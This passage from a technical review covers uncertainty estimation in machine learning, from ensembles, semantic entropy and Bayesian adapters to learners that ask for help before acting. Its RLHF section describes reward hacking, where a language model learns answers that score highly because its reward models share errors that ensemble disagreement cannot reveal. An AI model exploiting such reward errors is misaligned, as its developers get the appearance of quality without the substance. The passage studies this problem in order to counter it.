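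Kirsch tested the idea on single networks by looking for the hidden members. From one very wide network trained on digits, he extracted ten overlapping parts, chosen to differ as much as possible while still fitting the training data. Together they recovered nearly all the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble of ten networks of that width. For large image classifiers, he removed the step that averages over regions of the picture and treated each region's prediction as a separate vote, with mixed results. Kirsch says the extraction is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it, because a procedure that rewards difference may create disagreement that played no part in the original network.

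The collapse may not be universal or always harmful. When Kirsch repeated the experiment with wider networks on digits, mutual information fell but OOD detection improved slightly, since a score can shrink everywhere and still rank inputs well. In language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement fell slowly, by about 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, while errors common to all members fell faster. Bayes' rule doesn't require a collapse either, since the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network can stay uncertain away from the data.

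### Training networks to disagree

If ordinary training doesn't produce rival hypotheses, a designer can look for them deliberately. De Mathelin and colleagues do this by learning a distribution over weights that is as spread out as the data allow. Their method, maximum weight entropy, minimises

average training error − λ × entropy of the weight distribution

where λ sets how much spread is worth a given increase in error. The distribution stays narrow in directions where small changes in the weights would spoil the fit, and widens where they have no effect. In the two-weight model, a distribution that let the weights vary together could widen without limit in the direction that leaves the training scores unchanged. The answers for the cloudy tank would then approach an even split between "tank" and "no tank".

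On the two crescents, maximum weight entropy produced uncertainty in the empty corners that the deep ensemble had missed. In a benchmark against more than 30 other methods, it ranked among the top three for OOD detection in every configuration. But it cannot distinguish useful uncertainty from useless uncertainty. De Mathelin and colleagues show that the weaker the signal a weight receives in training, the more widely it can spread, so weights on pixels that are always black would spread most. The model would then be uncertain about any mark in the corner of a digit image, and averaging its predictions could cause the same loss of accuracy that Izmailov and colleagues found.

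In reinforcement learning, a lack of disagreement among ensemble members stops an agent from exploring. Vashishtha explains that when an agent has not yet found any reward, all members train on the same unrewarded experience and tend to agree that unvisited places are worthless too. An earlier remedy adds a fixed, randomly initialised network to each member. Training cancels that network's effect where there are data, but its random predictions persist elsewhere.

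Vashishtha's own method adds invented observations, drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, and trains networks on randomly weighted mixtures of real and invented data. If the designer gives the invented data the weight of ten observations and there are 990 real ones, the invented data carry about 1% of the total weight. They have little influence near the real data, but elsewhere they are the only data the networks have. This method makes the prior easier to state, because a designer may know more about plausible outcomes than about plausible network weights, but the designer still has to anticipate where the networks should be uncertain.

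Diversify and Disambiguate, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a shared network with several output heads. Training requires every head to fit the labelled data and rewards the heads for giving different answers on actual, unlabelled examples of the new situation. If those examples include tanks under cloud, one head in the two-weight model could learn the "tank" rule and another the "sunny" rule, since both rules fit the labels but give different answers for every such photograph. A few extra labels then show which head to keep.

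Of these methods, this one addresses inductive ambiguity most directly, because it searches for conflicting rules instead of relying on random starts to produce them. It needs unlabelled examples from the new situation in advance. If the unlabelled photographs contain only sunny tanks and cloudy woods, the training objective can't separate the two rules. The heads may also differ on something irrelevant, and two heads may be too few when many rules fit.

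### The methods side by side

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Gaps it can represent | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very high, with many passes through the training data for each sample | The prior is sensible and the run is long enough | Any disagreement that the prior allows | Reproduces a bad prior; impractical for large networks |
| Variational inference | About twice the parameters, and several passes per prediction | A simple distribution, usually separate Gaussians, resembles the posterior | Variation around one solution | Drops rival solutions; misses gaps between clusters |
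| Laplace approximation | Low, after ordinary training | The posterior is Gaussian around the MAP estimate | Variation around one solution | The last-layer version cannot doubt its features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary training, and perhaps 30 passes per prediction | Random parts of one network stand in for posterior samples | Differences between those parts | Dropout rate largely sets the spread; parts can share one rule |
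| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | Random starts lead to different hypotheses | Rival solutions that training reaches from different starts | Members share biases; disagreement can shrink with network size |
| Distance-aware network | About one pass per prediction | Distance between features reflects relevant similarity | Unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the answer is in doubt | Fails when different things have the same features |
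| Evidential network | One pass per prediction | Training can teach the network how much evidence it has | Lack of evidence, in principle | Single labels do not determine the reported confidence; weak benchmark results |
| Conformal prediction | Low, but needs set-aside labelled data | New and set-aside examples are exchangeable | The average error rate on familiar data | Loses its guarantee under shift; coverage varies between inputs |
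| Maximum weight entropy | Training a distribution over weights, and several passes per prediction | Varied weights give varied predictions | Many hypotheses that fit the data | Can add doubt about irrelevant features |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Little more than one network | Unlabelled examples of the new situation are available | Rules that conflict on those examples | Misses conflicts that the unlabelled data do not contain |

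## Do the estimates hold up in large language models and agents?

Researchers tested most of the methods above on networks that learned one task from one dataset, so they could tell which inputs were unfamiliar. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text (pretraining), and developers then train it further on smaller datasets for particular uses (fine-tuning). Nobody can check a question against everything in the pretraining text, which makes "outside the training distribution" hard to define. A question may be worded in a new way even though hundreds of pages in the collection answer it.

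Pretraining also settles many ambiguities that the fine-tuning data leave open. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to sort animals, using only examples of house cats and dogs. Those examples don't show whether a lion counts as a cat, but the pretraining text does. In Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies an informative prior. Other questions stay open, such as what a particular user meant, and any mistakes in the prior carry over to anything developers build on it.

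The computation a posterior requires is a further problem. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes a posterior over all the weights of a modern large model as intractable. An ensemble of separately pretrained models would need a full pretraining run for each member. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes less computation, but the copies then differ only in what fine-tuning changed.

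### A posterior over small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model with little computation. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A Bayesian adapter keeps W fixed and has a posterior over the correction only. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) reduced the posterior further, to only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank. Their method needed about 1,000 extra parameters, and they could apply it to a model four times as large as earlier Bayesian language models.

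*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares an adapter trained with a posterior from the start with a Laplace approximation added after ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar school science questions from OpenBookQA and on two similar collections, the Laplace approximation had the smaller calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy). On exam questions in three of four more distant subjects, the adapter trained with a posterior had the smallest error of the methods tested. Its error was still 11.1 percentage points in computer science, 12.9 in health and 16.5 in law. It was also the most accurate method on five of the six collections other than OpenBookQA.

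These collections are unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data. The pretraining text probably included a great deal about law and health, so the results show how reliable an adapter's confidence remains when the subject changes, but not what happens when the pretraining text lacks the relevant information or is wrong.

An adapter's posterior helps little in that case. Suppose the designer fixes A and learns a posterior over B. The correction for an input x is BAx, which depends on x only through the 8 numbers in Ax. An input that is unusual only in the other 4,088 directions therefore causes no extra disagreement between posterior samples about that layer's correction. If pretraining taught the model a false fact that fine-tuning doesn't change, every sample from the posterior will probably contain the same error.

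### Semantic entropy

A simpler way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice. If the model hasn't learned when an obscure painter was born, it may give a different year each time. But differences in wording alone are misleading, since "1841" and "She was born in 1841" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which *HACK* (2025) credits to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), instead measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

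*HalluScan* (2026) describes how to calculate semantic entropy. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go into the same group. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. If six of ten answers give 1841, three give 1848 and one gives 1852, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Treating all ten wordings as different would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if every answer gave the same year.

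If all ten answers give the same wrong year, the semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that the measure captures only aleatoric uncertainty, so a repeated error is scored as reliable. Repeated answers from one model show only the spread of its own predictions, not its disagreement with other plausible models. For example, a model that has learned the "sunny" rule will answer "no tank" all ten times for a tank under a cloudy sky.

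Models often repeat the same error across sampled answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined questions that models had answered with false or invented claims. The share for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Semantic entropy is zero by definition in these cases, so it misses the errors. The probabilities of individual words still carried some information, as the median uncertainty computed from them was higher for false answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets.

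*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to follow instructions and found that over 68% of one class of confident errors survived ten resamplings. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples was hardly better than chance at separating errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the final layer's word probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The test is also severe because it excludes answers to which the models gave lower probabilities, but users are most likely to accept the confident answers that remain.

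Comparing different models can reveal some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) took the 5% of answers about which a single model looked least uncertain and measured how much other models disagreed with them. Disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference was smaller among answers about which the single model looked uncertain, so the comparison helped most where semantic entropy fails. The comparison still depends on the other models making different mistakes.

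### Reward models that share errors

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when an ensemble helps train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training also finds answers that score well because the reward model is mistaken, a problem called reward hacking. Such answers may be unlike any that people compared, so their scores depend on how the reward model generalises.

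A natural defence is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules from earlier work, which use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with the third rule subtracting half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus ½ × variance |
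|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Between A and B, the mean picks the bad answer, but both cautious rules pick the good one. All three rules prefer C to A. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score works provided that at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. Other methods need no ensemble. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) outputs a mean and a spread for each answer and lowers the reward when its uncertainty is high.

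In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which answers people should compare worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, particularly when the members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members had learned from the same text, and language models could still exploit the errors that all the members shared.

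Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what disagreement leaves out. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line. Adding members reduces only the individual part of the error, and we can't detect the shared part with any statistic computed from the scores. For example, if every reward model adds a point for length, the scores are the same as they would be if longer answers really were a point better. As with "tank" and "sunny", the only remedy is evidence from outside the ensemble.

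If all the members' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, an ensemble of J members is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent models. But they measured errors against the scores of another learned model, and they prove that independent noise in such a reference looks exactly like shared error, so the four models could be equivalent to more than 1.5 independent ones. The test also can't show how much of the correlation came from a common pretrained base.

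Searching for high-scoring answers makes the shared part of an ensemble's error more dangerous. When the ensemble picks the best of K candidate answers, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how far the winner's score overstates its quality grows with √(2 ln K). Going from 2 candidates to 32 raises the bound from 1.2 to 2.6 standard deviations of the ensemble's error.

Their most direct experiment used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. A perfect selector would have chosen a correct attempt for 36.7% of the problems. The best single reward model did so for 7.5%, and the average of all five for 10%. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement gave 10.8%, but the improvement was not reliable. In a broader comparison of all possible ensembles, using five models instead of one improved the choice slightly and reduced the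 inflation of the winning score. The model that wrote the attempts was tiny and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger systems.

### Bayesian updating in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some researchers have proposed that it does this by performing Bayesian inference implicitly. If so, its predictions would already average over hypotheses, and a single model could supply both kinds of uncertainty.

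One test uses the martingale property, which requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of its updated predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible next observation is. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, is still 2/3, so imagining more tosses cannot make the learner more confident in heads on average.

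A Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it takes in data it generated itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4 for this property. They gave each model a series of coin tosses and let it continue the series. After 50 observed tosses, most models behaved like a Bayesian learner for 25 more tosses but often drifted over 100. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property even over short continuations. The researchers concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, and that without the property there is no principled way to divide a model's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

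Results from later tests are more mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their previous answers in context. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of previous answers with five sampled separately from the same model removed most of the drift.

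More coherent predictions were not always better calibrated. The five starting answers lowered the calibration error from 17.6% to 12.8% on a set of general knowledge questions, but raised it from 12.7% to 19.7% on common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not make a model's beliefs accurate. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer with full confidence satisfies the property.

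In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their posteriors directly. Their main test, ProteinWorld, uses fictional proteins so that models can't rely on remembered facts. The prompt lists eight possible protein classes, their priors, and how likely each experimental result is for each class. The model chooses up to six experiments and reports its probabilities after each. Five open models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did.

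Letting models reason at length before answering changed the result. Three recent open models came close to the exact posterior, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic slips. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed but did poorly without a way to run one. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

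So the 2024 verdict no longer holds for reasoning models on problems of this kind. But ProteinWorld supplies the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods, and tests only whether a model can apply Bayes' rule to them. In the tank story, this would be like giving the model a prompt that already included "sunny" as a rival explanation. Filbry and colleagues also ran a game of twenty questions, in which models had to propose the candidate animals themselves. Reasoning helped there too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. Because that test measured each model against its own likelihoods, it doesn't show whether the beliefs were right.

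Consistency also depended on asking the questions in one conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and basic probability rule had a failure rate above half. Within one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the open model Gemma 4. A system that needs stable beliefs about its hypotheses would therefore have to store them explicitly, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

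### Robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position, and outputs movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. An ensemble would require at least two such policies, so Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate uncertainty from a single policy in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*.

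The method applies the Gaussian process variance formula with an RBF kernel to the policy's internal features. It records the features of the training demonstrations and measures how far a new situation lies from them. The formula doesn't use the demonstrated actions, so fitting it requires no further training and leaves the policy unchanged. One version, the context head, uses features from the vision-language part of the network, and the other, the decoder head, uses features from just before the network outputs a movement.

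Keller and colleagues tested both heads on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, with ten simulated household tasks, three of which were in the training data. For comparison, they measured the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Each method also chose 75 demonstrations to request, and the policy trained on them along the way. The table gives averages over three training runs.

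| Measure | Context head | Decoder head | Two-policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with failure rate, across tasks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC for failure within a task, standard starts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for failure within a task, altered inputs | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Success after 75 requests | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| GPU minutes to score 500 starting situations | 0.8 | 8.9 | 38.8 |

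Requesting demonstrations at random led to 54.7% success, less than with any of the three signals, so all three were useful for choosing what to learn next. The heads matched the ensemble with much less compute. They may have outperformed random requests partly because their requests never repeated a demonstration, while those of the other methods sometimes did.

All three signals predicted which tasks the robot would fail, but counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than any of them. A robot facing a new task in someone's kitchen has no such count, so an automatic substitute is still valuable. Within a task, the signals predicted outcomes much less well, partly because of chance. After ten rounds of training, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no measure of the starting situation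 could predict.

To create clearer differences, Keller and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by rewording instructions, dimming the lights or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. The heads then predicted failure within a task considerably better. They also detected some unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. The decoder head perfectly separated normal cases from those where the instruction came from another training task and named objects absent from the scene.

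Unfamiliarity was still an imperfect predictor of failure. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty without reducing success, while some scene changes that the decoder head detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 percentage points. The experimenters also chose these changes themselves and tested them in a single simulated benchmark, so the scores could be quite different for a real robot with a fault nobody anticipated.

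How well an estimate detects a shift can depend heavily on the features it uses. When Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 centimetres, the context head's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Two-policy disagreement and the decoder head both scored 0.62. A separate head detected every case by reading only the position and other state readings, before the network mixed them with images and words.

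## When should a learner ask for help or hold back?

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Even with a perfect measure of its uncertainty, the robot would have to choose between acting on its best guess, asking a person, and doing nothing. A wrong guess may do permanent damage, asking takes up people's limited time, and doing nothing leaves the coffee unmade.

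### Answer correctly or ask

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) models this choice as a game, called KWIK learning. An opponent secretly picks the true hypothesis from a list that the learner also has, then presents inputs one at a time in any order. For each input, the learner either answers or abstains. If any answer is wrong by more than a set error ε, the learner loses the whole game. If it abstains, it sees the label. A successful learner loses with probability at most δ and abstains at most a fixed number of times, whatever inputs the opponent chooses.

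If a learner has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the correct one, and the labels contain no noise, a method called enumeration never gives a wrong answer. It is version space learning with the option to ask for a label. The learner gives an answer for a new input only when all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. Otherwise, it asks for the label and discards the hypotheses that were wrong.

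Suppose the list contains four rules for labelling photographs. The first, which is the true rule, labels any tank "yes". The other three do the same, but each has one exception, for snow, night or fog respectively.

| New photograph | Any tank | Except in snow | Except at night | Except in fog | Learner | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on a clear day | yes | yes | yes | yes | answers "yes" | 4 |
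| Tank in snow | yes | no | yes | yes | asks, sees "yes" | 3 |
| Tank at night | yes | discarded | no | yes | asks, sees "yes" | 2 |
| Tank in fog | yes | discarded | discarded | no | asks, sees "yes" | 1 |
| Tank in snow at night | yes | discarded | discarded | discarded | answers "yes" | 1 |

The learner asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so each label removes at least one of them. The true rule always stays, so a learner with four rules can ask at most three times, and a learner with N rules at most N − 1 times. If the label for the snowy tank had been "no", only the rule with the snow exception would have remained, and one question would have been enough.

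Enumeration doesn't use prior probabilities, so a learner that relies on it would ask for help with the tank under cloud regardless of whether the prior favoured "sunny" by 3 bits or by 20.

Noisy labels make this more expensive, because one surprising label no longer rules a hypothesis out. In the simplest case, the learner must estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε. It can do so after

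(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

tosses. For an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 tosses, and for an error of 0.05 it is 738. Without noise, a single observation of the probability itself would have settled the matter.

A learner can still manage an infinite list of hypotheses if they have enough in common. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d input numbers, and the learner has to find the weights. If it has seen that (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1, it can work out that (0, 1, 1) gives 2. It has to ask about (0, 0, 1), because that is not a combination of the earlier inputs. Without noise, it needs at most d labels. With noise, the bound that Li, Littman and Walsh cite grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 16.

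In its 2016 talk, MIRI presented the game as a model of inductive ambiguity and named two weaknesses. The true hypothesis has to be on the list, and the method works only for very simple hypothesis classes.

### Questions nobody needs answered

A learner can also find many ambiguities that nobody cares about. Suppose its list contains the plain rule "any tank" and a million variants, each with an exception for a different future photograph. If the plain rule is right, the enumeration learner will ask about all one million photographs, and the answer will be "yes" every time. A learner that always answered "yes" without asking would make at most one mistake, whichever rule is right, because each variant differs from the plain rule on only one photograph.

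Less contrived lists of rules can have the same problem. One example is the list of rules that output "yes" only when certain features, chosen from n possible ones, are all present. Li, Littman and Walsh note that a learner that guesses "no" when unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never guess wrongly may need to request on the order of 2^(n/2) labels. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may need about a million labels.

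One remedy is to assign a loss to each question and ask only when the expected loss from acting is greater. For the learner with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "sunny", the answer "no tank" has a 1 in 9 chance of being wrong for the tank under cloud. If missing a tank loses 100 points and asking loses 1, the expected loss from acting is 11.1 points and the learner should ask. If it is sorting holiday photographs and a mistake loses 2 points, the expected loss is 0.22 and it should guess. The calculation changes if one label would settle many later cases. With 50 similar photographs to come, guessing on all of them would lose about 11 points on average, so the learner should ask once even when sorting holiday photographs.

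*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) includes a reward for abstaining in the training objective of a language model. The model can end an answer at any point with a special action that hands the question to a fallback, such as a refusal or a referral to someone else. This action earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which the designer adjusts to control how often the model abstains. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, then a model with a 20% chance of success does better to abstain, because continuing has an expected reward of only 0.2 (leaving aside a penalty for departing from the original model).

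A penalty for asking reduces the number of questions by making the learner rely on its probabilities, which may come entirely from the prior. If the prior favours "sunny" by 20 bits, the expected loss from missing the tank falls from 11.1 points to about 0.0001, and the learner no longer asks.

### Acting where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to decide which disagreements between models should prompt a learner to ask for help. The learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never resets. It has a list of models of the demonstrator, each giving a probability for every action. It updates its posterior over these models only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

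At each step, the learner ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns. It takes each action with that lowest probability and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

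Suppose a learner that imitates a driver can brake or swerve, and has three models:

| | Posterior | Brake | Swerve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 39% | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model C | 1% | 0 | 1 | |
| Learner with α = 0.05 | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learner with α = 0.005 | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α at 0.05, the learner drops model C and usually brakes. With α at 0.005, it keeps model C, which stops it from braking on its own even though the model's probability is only 1%.

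If the learner considered every hypothesis, it might never act. The list can in theory contain every computer program that computes a policy, and for any action, some program gives that action a probability of zero. The lowest probability would then be zero for every action, so the learner would always ask for help. The cutoff α prevents this. If the plain rule has half the prior and the million variants share the rest equally, the cutoff also removes the variants, since each has a probability of only 1 in 2 million. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar list, in which one model departs from the demonstrator at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. In their example, each observation raises the posterior probability of the true model only very slightly.

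The cutoff α can also remove the true rule. In the example of the tank under cloud, with odds of 8 to 1 against the "tank" rule, a learner with α = 0.05 keeps both rules. Because they disagree completely, it is certain to ask for help, even though the model average is 89% confident of "no tank". With α = 0.2, the learner drops the "tank" rule and wrongly answers "no tank" without asking.

### The cost of a small cutoff

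Cohen and colleagues prove bounds for both risks. Write w for the prior probability of the true demonstrator model. The true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far below w. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink toward zero, although the learner may never stop asking entirely. With two actions, w = 1/9 and α = 0.01, the true model drops out with probability at most 9%, and the bound on the sum is 456 million. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces the maximum dropout probability to 0.9% but makes the bound on the sum a thousand times larger.

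The learner asked far less often in a simulation. It imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, and had about half a million models of her preferences. A client quit if the recommendations clearly departed from what that client wanted. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Only about 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4% of them. The theoretical bound for that α is above 10⁴², far too loose to predict the number of questions. But the learner's models included the true agent, and the simulation was simple enough for the learner to compute its posterior exactly.

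The guarantee about unwanted events also depends on the true model staying among the top ones. While it does, the probability that the learner chooses an action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Including the times the learner asks for help, the total probability of an action at any step is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero.

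For an event with probability p if the demonstrator acted throughout the first t steps, Cohen and colleagues bound the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model stays among the top ones. Let s be the right-hand side of the query bound and M = ln(t²s / 27p). The bound is

t²s / [M − 3 ln ln(1 + e^(M/3))]³

The bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly. With s at 456 million and only ten steps, the bound falls below 1 only when p is far below 1 in 10^1,000. The theorem shows that very unlikely events stay unlikely in principle, but it gives no useful bound for an ordinary accident rate.

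All of these results require the list to contain the true demonstrator. The result about unwanted events also requires the environment to respond the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose the action. The designer has to set α below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance for estimating w. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrator actions, which would usually raise the true model's probability.

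### Lava

A person's instructions can be ambiguous too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with dirt and grass in mind. When the robot later encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalize, it takes the shortest route across it.

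Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The assumption is that Alice probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. In the model,

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × R)

where R is the intended reward that a robot following the stated function would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If the training maps contain no lava, R is the same whatever the intended reward for lava is. Alice's function is then equally likely under all of those possibilities, and the posterior over the reward for lava equals the prior.

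Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour over dirt takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to three values for lava: −50, 0 and +50.

| Route | Lava is −50 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −34 | 16 | 66 | 16 | −34 |
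| Detour | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its average reward drives across the lava, as it would if it took Alice's function literally, because the mean value of lava is zero here and averaging ignores the uncertainty around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

The same caution is a disadvantage if the unknown terrain is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their planner would also avoid a giant pot of gold, which in the table would lose 54 points. They expect to solve this problem mainly by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. If the robot could ask about lava before it set out, it would choose the better route in each case and average 31.3 points. Even the robot that maximises the average would therefore benefit from asking, as long as the question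 used up less than 15 points. On a map where no sensible route goes near lava, the answer could not change the plan, so the question would be worth nothing. The robot could use this as another way to filter out irrelevant questions, but it would have to work out its plan under each possible answer before it knew whether to ask.

Worst-case planning can also keep a robot from acting at all. Rewards are relative, so the planner has to compare them with a reference point. If staying still always counts as zero, the robot will move only when moving is better under every reward function it still considers. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with a reference based on what the robot would typically encounter in the training environment. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

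They tested the method on grid maps where 5% of the test squares were lava. In the hardest version, the robot had no label for lava and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers. It still largely avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had the harder task of explaining behaviour planned on those categories with a reward that was linear in the raw numbers. In another test, two sensors agreed on every training map but disagreed about lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. Similarly, an agent unsure about the goal in CoinRun could collect the coin and then run to the end of the level.

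### When one mistake is permanent

For a robot surgeon or a self-driving car, a low average error rate may not be enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore scores a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps. The learner in the paper can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

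The first result is that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so asking about one section gives the learner no information about the others. The learner never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from those guesses compound.

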